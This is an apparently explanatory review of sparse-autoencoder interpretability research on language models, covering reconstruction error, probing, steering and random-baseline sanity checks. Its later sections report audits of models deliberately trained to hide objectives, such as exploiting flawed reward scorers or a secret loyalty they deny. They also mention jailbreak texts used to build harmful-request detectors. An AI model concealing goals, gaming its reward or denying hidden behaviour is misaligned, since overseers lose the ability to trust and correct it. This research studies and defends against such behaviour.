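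In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as the number of latents grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as L0 did. The same was true for individual tokens. At other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. A constant nonlinear part would help explain why the error in the GPT-4 scaling law levels off, but only partly. The total error in Gemma 2 9B appeared to level off above the nonlinear part, suggesting that some linear error would remain even in a very wide SAE.

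Engels and colleagues then tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind, using one SAE from Gemma 2 9B in which the two were about the same size. They trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and a language model's explanations of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation. All three differences are consistent with a difference in kind, but the first two are small, and even for the linear part, the new SAE left more than half the variance unexplained.

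Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the linear part. The nonlinear part therefore contributes to the increase in loss in every SAE where it remains, and can't be dismissed as noise that has no effect on the network.

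They propose that the error has three sources:

error = missing features + dense component + introduced error

A dense component is anything that a sum of a few directions can't represent, such as noise spread over many dimensions. Introduced error comes from slight errors in the directions or strengths of the latents that the SAE did learn. Engels and colleagues expect missing features and the dense component to appear mostly as linear error, and introduced error as nonlinear error.

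To check this, they needed activations with a known composition, so they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations. They removed some latents to imitate missing features, then added noise before the SAE to imitate the dense component and after it to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added before the SAE, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added after it. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. Even with no added noise, the supposedly nonlinear share changed as they removed features.

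Superposition is one reason for caution about the split. In the earlier example that stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, the best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of either feature. If an SAE missed one of them, half of that feature's variance would count as nonlinear error, even though the feature has an ordinary direction. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the nonlinear part as an upper limit on introduced error. It may well include missing features that a linear map can't separate from the others.

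### Missing features

The evidence for missing features is strongest for the linear part of the error. Adding latents reduces this part, as one would expect if the new latents represent features that were previously absent. Some specific features also appear to be missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their 34-million-latent SAE.

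If an SAE misses features because it has too few latents to cover general text, training it on a narrower domain should help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers, or about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models, and preserved the network's loss better. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

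O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the linear regression. A linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, so less linear structure was left over. They describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. However, they also report a higher value for the nonlinear part, which they define as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. Taken at face value, this means the nonlinear error grew in amount as well as in proportion. Specialising therefore seems to help with missing features but not with whatever causes the rest of the error.

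Part of the gain may also come from how uniform the text is. O'Neill and colleagues put every question in the same format, partly so that the SAE would not need latents for differences in layout. An SAE trained on such text has less to represent than one trained on the whole web, but it would probably do worse on other text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a Llama 3.1 8B SAE trained on chat conversations to study inputs that differ from a model's usual data. Those inputs activated more latents and often had larger reconstruction errors.

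A feature can stay in the error even when the SAE has enough latents and training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical analysis of SAEs at their optimum, shows that a feature can remain there stably if it varies widely while each latent is off. A stronger sparsity penalty allows this in more cases.

When an SAE has no latent for a feature that appears only with a broader one, the broader feature's latent can write part of the missing feature. Suppose the network has one direction for dogs and a perpendicular one for labradors, and the SAE has a latent only for dogs. If a fifth of the dogs are labradors, the squared error is smallest when the dog latent also writes 0.2 of the labrador direction. Every dog's reconstruction then contains 0.2 of that direction, although the correct amount is 1 for labradors and 0 for other dogs. A linear map that can read both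 directions could still predict the whole error, so it would count as linear error.

The linear part of the error may include dense features, which are active on most tokens, as well as rare features that lack their own latent. Engels suggests that SAEs systematically miss subspaces containing dense features. Representing each one would take up one of the SAE's few active latents on most tokens. Gurnee gave an example from GPT-2 Small, where information about a token's position in the text occupies about 20 dimensions. Reconstructing the position accurately would take about 20 active latents on every token, in addition to those needed to represent the words. Engels and colleagues suggest handling such features with a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents. This would reduce the error, but part of the reconstruction would no longer be sparse.

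### Features that are not single directions

Some features have more than one dimension. Engels found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and that they use these circles to produce their answers. So real models contain a weekday circle like the one in the earlier example, which an SAE approximated with eight latents.

A circular feature can produce either linear or nonlinear error. If the SAE has no latents for the plane in which the circle lies, it misses the whole circle, and a linear map can recover it by copying the two coordinates. If the SAE has eight evenly spaced latents and uses the nearest one, the error depends on which latent that is. The error points one way just before a latent's direction and the opposite way just after it, so the best linear map would predict only about 5% of it. Circular features could therefore produce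 nonlinear error even if the network reads every feature linearly.

Circular features can't easily explain an error that stays constant as the dictionary grows, because adding latents quickly shrinks the error in reconstructing them. Features with more dimensions would explain it better, but Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not prove that any error would remain with an unlimited number of latents.

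Some features may not even lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" representations of this kind in recurrent networks trained on synthetic sequences. Engels and colleagues mention that the dense component might contain such features, but they did not look for them in a language model's errors.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) argues that SAEs miss the way features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". An SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum of separate directions, which has no term for a combination unless that combination has its own latent. Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. This second model had a linear part and a part that used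 products of pairs of latents.

Claflin then repeated Gurnee's test. The SAE's reconstructions did 2.99 times as much damage as random errors, and adding the predicted error reduced this to 2.1 times. This extends Gurnee's result to a newer and larger network. But the test used the same kind of random errors, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies to it too. When Claflin trained the SAE and the second model together, the KL divergence was 51.6% lower than with an ordinary SAE.

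The gains are weaker evidence about combinations of latents than the argument needs. In the first experiment, the linear part alone reduced the KL divergence by 29.8%, and the part with products reduced it by 0.9%. In the second, the reductions were 50.9% and 8.6%. A linear function of the latents involves no combinations, and an SAE could incorporate it by changing the directions its latents write. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of individual latents. The products helped, using few parameters, but they mostly repaired the same errors as the linear part.

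### Encoder mistakes and information from earlier layers

A third explanation is that the dictionary is good but the encoder selects latents from it poorly. The encoder has to select the active latents in a single step, so Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower algorithm called gradient pursuit. It repeatedly adds the latent that would best reduce the remaining error, readjusting the latents' strengths as it goes. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same.

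Gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that it mostly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage. A poor choice of latents is therefore unlikely to cause most of the nonlinear error. The encoder could still be a cause, because gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of latents. It also uses the directions the SAE learned with its original encoder, so any mistakes in them would remain.

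Latents from other parts of the network recovered somewhat more of the nonlinear error. SAEs trained on the outputs of earlier layers, which add up to the activation, might capture something that the layer's own SAE missed. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of the attention output, the MLP output and the previous residual stream. Each reconstruction predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this result is partly circular because the definition of the error includes that reconstruction.

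A preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, suggests that errors may carry intermediate results that later layers turn into recognisable features. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject across a clause, as in "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the error terms from the residual stream destroyed the performance of the part of the network under study, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it, so those latents apparently depended on something in the errors. The proposed explanation is that the network spreads some features over several layers, so that no single layer contains them in finished form. But Shi and colleagues note that this alone would not force an SAE at one layer to reconstruct badly.

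In a discussion of the same study, a commenter offered a more mundane explanation. Without the error terms, the activation may be unlike any the later layers received in training, so they fail to compute the features they normally would. This is probably not the full explanation, because inserting the error terms from a sentence with the other verb form made the network favour that form. The errors must therefore contain some information about the sentence. The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear parts separately to find out which contains this information.

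## Tasks where sparse autoencoders lose to simple probes, and tasks where they help

SAE errors contain information that a model's later layers use, but a person working with the SAE may not need that information. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks. SAEs mostly lost when the task was to detect or produce a concept chosen in advance. They did better when the task was to find out which concepts mattered.

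### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs are a step towards understanding models, they should already help with some task outside interpretability. In 2025 they reported trying to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help doing harm, whether or not the model refused. They trained probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

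The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. This gave 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 examples formed an out-of-distribution test, which differed systematically from the training data by using other datasets, other jailbreaks and other harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

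The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A linear probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test.

Smith and colleagues found that probes on about 20 SAE latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe out of distribution. No single latent could fit even the training data. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to have an advantage out of distribution, because a probe that reads every coordinate of an activation can pick up accidental regularities in its training data, while a probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the main concepts.

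One possible reason the SAE probes did worse was that the SAEs, from Gemma Scope, had not been trained on the chat model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant further difference.

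### Probing the reconstruction

The failure of a probe on 20 latents doesn't prove that the SAE lost anything, because the missing information might be spread over 200 others. A probe on the reconstruction is a cleaner test. The reconstruction x̂ has as many coordinates as the activation x, so the experimenter can train the same kind of probe on both without selecting any latents. If e is the reconstruction error and w is the list of the probe's weights, then

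w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

A probe on x̂ lacks the last term. Since the experimenter trains a new probe on x̂, it can correct for shrinkage and use any other direction in x̂ that carries the same information. But it can't recover information that no linear combination of x̂'s coordinates contains.

The two-dimensional SAE from the first section, which reconstructed (1.0, 0.2) as (1, 0), shows how such a loss can stay hidden. Suppose that harmful requests in the training data have the activation (1.1, 0.2) and harmless ones have (1.0, 0). The SAE reconstructs them as (1.1, 0) and (1.0, 0), so a new probe on x̂ can still separate them by the first coordinate. Suppose also that in the test data the first coordinate is always 1.0, and only the second distinguishes harmful requests. A probe on the original activations that uses the second coordinate would still work. But the SAE reconstructs both kinds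 of request as (1, 0), so the probe on x̂ cannot separate them.

Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern. The table shows how much worse the probe on the reconstruction performed than the probe on the original activation.

| SAE | Training data | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

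If these gaps are in AUROC, like the other scores, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions misranked about 1 in 20 out-of-distribution pairs, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The loss was barely detectable on in-distribution data. Tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the out-of-distribution gap by only about a fifth. The same tuning had closed about half the gap for probes on latents, so part of that improvement probably came from concentrating the information in fewer latents rather than from losing less of it.

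The out-of-distribution gap depends on both how much information the autoencoder loses and which directions the probe learned to use in training. A probe trained on the new kinds of request might close some of the gap using the same reconstructions.

Smith and colleagues suggest two other reasons the SAE probes may have failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Or the SAE may represent accidental regularities just as well as the relevant concepts, so that limiting a probe to a few latents does not favour the right ones. They now doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this kind of test. The experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to make research on improving SAEs a lower priority, though they kept SAEs as one tool among others.

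### A hundred and thirteen datasets

Harmful intent might simply be a bad fit for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as telling whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those latents.

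The researchers asked whether SAE probes would improve the results of a hypothetical practitioner who already had five other methods, including logistic regression on the original activations and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and applies it to the test data. When the validation data would have been misleading, because its labels were corrupted or the test data differed from it, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

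| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes were the choice on 14 of 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from SAEs at any size |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression was better on average |
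| Shifted test data | 8 tasks, for example with translated text | Logistic regression usually generalised better |

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A person reading the latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this.

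Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the values at the last token. When they switched to the highest values, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the baselines also included a probe that reads the whole text and learns which tokens to attend to. The team writes in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly vanished once they found a strong baseline.

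These tasks cover a much wider range of topics than harmful intent, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found a benchmark based on them to be the most reliable of those he audited. But they test information loss less directly. The SAE probes used at most 128 latents and improved as that number grew, so leaving out the other latents may explain some of the shortfall. Engels reads the results as a sign that SAEs don't fully capture the concepts a model uses, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a list of the true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage.

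### Steering

SAEs also lost to simpler methods at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its text expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering and detection methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts at each of four layers. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero.

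| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE at both tasks, although the SAE steered better than the linear probe.

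Lost information explains little of this. Wu and colleagues steered with an SAE by adding a latent's direction to the original activation, which left the rest of the activation unchanged, including everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. In detection, using labelled examples to choose the latent closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the SAE and difference in means, so much of the gap came from automatic labels that did not fit their latents well.

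Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the problem of labels. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that also seemed likely to steer the model. They tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. With tags from several of the sites, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs somewhat, because the concepts differ and they had selected latents that were likely to work. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler concepts than it had in *AxBench*. But the experiment shows that the SAEs' original scores understated what well-chosen latents can do.

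### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all of these tasks, the experimenter knows the concept before starting. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this puts SAEs at a disadvantage. The experimenter can collect examples of the concept and train a probe on the original activation, which contains at least as much information as the SAE's reconstruction. If the experimenter doesn't know the concept, they have nothing to train a probe on, but an SAE can provide a list of candidates.

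Their main example is a method that Movva and others developed earlier for generating hypotheses about text. One dataset pairs news headlines with a measure of how much readers engaged with each. The method trains an SAE on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and selects the latents that best predict engagement. A language model then describes what each selected latent responds to, and these descriptions become hypotheses of the form "headlines that contain X get more engagement".

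In this case, the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The alternatives were selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, asking a language model for hypotheses, and older methods based on topics or short phrases. Movva helped develop the method and co-wrote the argument for using SAEs this way, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

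An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. For example, a latent that fires on only two-thirds of the headlines about protests may still correlate with engagement strongly enough to suggest the right hypothesis. A researcher can then label every headline for protests and test the hypothesis without using the SAE again. A detector built on the same latent would miss a third of the protest headlines, and nobody would check the ones it missed.

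Researchers have used SAEs in a similar way to study language models through their outputs and training data. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, in which researchers used SAE latents to find that the larger model was better at reproducing archaic spellings in historical texts. In another comparison, they used latents to find that human preference data, which is used to train chatbots, often favoured toxic responses. These findings are useful, but they don't show that the researchers needed an SAE.

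SAEs can reveal flaws in a dataset, but simpler methods have sometimes found the same flaws. An SAE latent for question marks showed Smith and colleagues that their harmless examples included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have used this difference instead of harmful intent, so they removed it before the final comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too. They doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found a comparable flaw with both methods. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. An SAE latent first drew their attention to this. When they then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

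The SAE did better in a third case. The output of a latent that fired on ungrammatical text differed from many of the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the original label on 25% of them. Logistic regression had flagged many of the same sentences, but on the mislabelled examples the latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. A single latent is probably less able to fit wrong labels than a probe with thousands of weights.

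A task can therefore involve an unknown concept without requiring an SAE. A probe trained to separate two datasets can also reveal an unexpected difference between them, if someone examines what the probe responds to. The SAE still has the advantage of listing several differences separately, while the probe mixes them into one direction.

Concepts missing from an SAE matter more for some tasks than for others. A monitor for harmful requests needs all the information that distinguishes them from harmless ones, including whatever the SAE dropped. A researcher looking for hypotheses can use a readable but incomplete list of concepts, as long as there is another way to check them. If an SAE represents six of ten relevant concepts, the researcher has six leads to check, but a monitor that relies on the SAE misses four kinds of request.

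### Audits for hidden behaviour

Auditing a model for hidden behaviour is partly a search for unknown concepts. In a blind audit that Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: pleasing the systems that scored its responses in training, even where it had learned that their scoring was flawed. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not succeed. The audit shows that SAEs can contribute to such a search, but not how much they added, because the teams could combine several methods.

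A partial list is also of limited use to an auditor who wants to declare a model safe. The auditor can investigate a suspicious latent that fires, but if none fires, the behaviour may be absent or the SAE may have no latent for it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured how much individual tools help in auditing models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

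With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though some other tools that read or alter activations helped on the models that were easiest to audit. The best tools needed no access to activations. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on them and returned the results. The most successful of these tools, which had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

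A method without SAEs did much better on this discovery task, which counts against a general claim that SAEs excel at finding unknowns. But the result depends on both the SAE and how well the agent uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could bring up relevant evidence without helping the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. The SAE tool also listed only the latents that fired on 50 generic prompts. A latent for a secret loyalty might not appear if none of the prompts touched on politics. An auditor who could choose the prompts might get more from the same SAE.

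## Whether good reconstruction means the right features were found

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to check whether an SAE's latents match them. An SAE could explain most of the variance with directions that the network never uses. To test for this problem, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They also used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they had fixed some weights at or near random values.

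### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. They built each artificial activation by adding up the features present in it, about 20 on average, each with a random strength of around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

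In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. The other version was meant to be more realistic, and its feature frequencies had a long tail, from about 6% of samples for the most common features to about three in a million for the rarest. The table shows the share of features that each type of SAE recovered. A Matryoshka SAE has smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own.

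| SAE type | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

On the long-tailed data, the three types that recovered less than a tenth of the features still explained about 71% of the variance. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67%, although each recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

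### How an SAE can explain 71% of the variance with so few features

On the long-tailed data, a few common features account for most of the variance. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% to 9% of features make up about 50% to 59% of all occurrences. The features have similar strengths, so their shares of the variance are about the same as their shares of occurrences. An SAE that reconstructed only the most common 7% to 9% would already explain more than half the variance. The most common 43% make up about 99% of occurrences, so the features that TopK missed would hardly affect its explained variance. They could still matter to a user, such as an auditor looking for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens and so adds almost nothing to the variance.

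Rarity can't explain the result when the features are equally frequent. In that case, the SAEs must have explained most of the variance with directions that match no feature. This is possible because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly well. Even among random directions, the closest one to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting that direction at the best strength removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each further latent removed 12% of what remained, 20 latents would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. An SAE would do worse with random directions, because its encoder has to select all 20 in a single step. But explaining 67% of the variance doesn't require latents that match the features.

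### Whether the artificial data are a fair test

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the training objective is at fault, because it rewards any sparse reconstruction, whether or not it uses the true features. TopK's success with equal frequencies is hard to explain this way, because its main objective is also to reconstruct the activation with a limited number of latents, yet it found nearly every feature. BatchTopK differs mainly in applying the limit to a whole batch, and it found almost none. The objective may permit wrong solutions, but something else must determine whether training ends up in one. The researchers suggest that TopK's simpler mechanism is more stable on this kind of data, but they did not test this.

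The artificial activations are also more crowded than real ones, which could make features harder to find. They have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B typically had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The ratio of total features to dimensions, however, is 32, the same as the ratio of latents to dimensions in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models.

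Crowding matters because features interfere with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce a false signal of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 along the direction of an absent one. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the false signal would be about 0.26. An encoder could therefore more easily tell present features from absent ones in the second case, at least if real features had random directions and similar strengths, which nobody knows.

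Korznikov and colleagues also acknowledge that their features are limited in occurring independently of one another. They argue that SAEs that fail on independent features are unlikely to do better on correlated ones. To check, they ran the same four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features arranged in hierarchies. TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, it explained 90% of the variance, and the average best match between true and learned directions had a cosine similarity of 0.64. BatchTopK needed 100 active latents to explain 89%, and its average similarity was 0.49. Because the two SAEs explained almost the same share of the variance, that measure could not show that TopK had found better directions.

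Other SAEs have done better on the same benchmark. Chanin, one of the benchmark's creators, trained 35 SAEs of five types, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with its recommended settings. When he paired each latent with a different true feature, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79 for almost all of the SAEs. His measure differs slightly from the one Korznikov and colleagues used, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but his results make it less likely that such SAEs always miss nearly all the true features. The share of features an SAE recovers evidently depends on the data and the type of SAE, and probably on the training settings too, so the 9% is not an estimate for real language models.

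### Random baselines on language models

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues had no true features to compare with. They reasoned that if an SAE's success depends on learning the right directions, an SAE that can't learn them should do much worse. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

- A **frozen decoder** keeps the directions that latents write at their random starting values. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, learns as usual.
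- A **soft-frozen decoder** can adjust those directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder again learns as usual.
- A **frozen encoder** keeps the directions that latents read at their random starting values. Training can change only the threshold at which each latent fires and the direction it writes.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had about 74,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

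Besides explained variance, the comparison used three tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. In the interpretability test, one copy of GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. Another copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on one or a few latents. Causal editing replaces some of a word's latents with those of another word. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

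These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

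The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the body, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline did this well on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder was clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents, and the frozen decoder was much worse at editing.

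The gap in reconstruction is also larger than it looks, since the soft-frozen SAE left 1.4 times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained one (21% versus 15%). The SAE with a frozen decoder left 43% unexplained.

On Llama 3 8B, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE again came close to the fully trained one, scoring 0.75 against 0.77 for probing with one latent and 0.52 against 0.53 for editing. The editing result means little, though, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. Such an edit gets no credit for changing the intended fact but almost full credit for leaving other facts alone. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed no better than chance, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAEs on Llama were barely above 0.5, as were those at layer 19 of Gemma, so matching them on editing is easy.

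### What the baselines could still learn

These SAEs learned more than the name "random baselines" suggests, because both the frozen and soft-frozen decoders are paired with a fully trained encoder. Sparse probing and the interpretability test depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so the baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.87 for interpretability come from trained encoders.

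Chanin showed how much this matters by damaging a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent was paired with another latent's decoder direction. In the other, he made all the weights random and set the threshold so that about as many latents fired as before. The probes used five latents.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
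|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined causal editing but had no noticeable effect on probing or interpretability, so a good score on either of those two tests is no evidence that the decoder has the right directions. The random SAE did clearly worse than the original on all three tests, and on the three other SAEBench tests that Chanin tried. His results are the closest thing to a published reply to Korznikov and colleagues, because they show that the tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing.

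For probing and interpretability, the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison. It scored 0.64 on probing with one latent, where chance is 0.5 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. So learning when latents should fire improves the scores. But part of Korznikov and colleagues' criticism still holds, because random directions do surprisingly well. In Chanin's test, the random SAE's margin over chance on sparse probing was about two-thirds of the original's. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by accident.

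The soft-frozen decoder is harder to interpret. Each latent must stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting direction, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly can't represent a given feature exactly, but its latents can still move a long way towards features. For example, a latent that starts in direction r, perpendicular to a feature's direction f, can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's success at editing therefore shows that directions can contain a large random component and still work, but not that random directions are enough.

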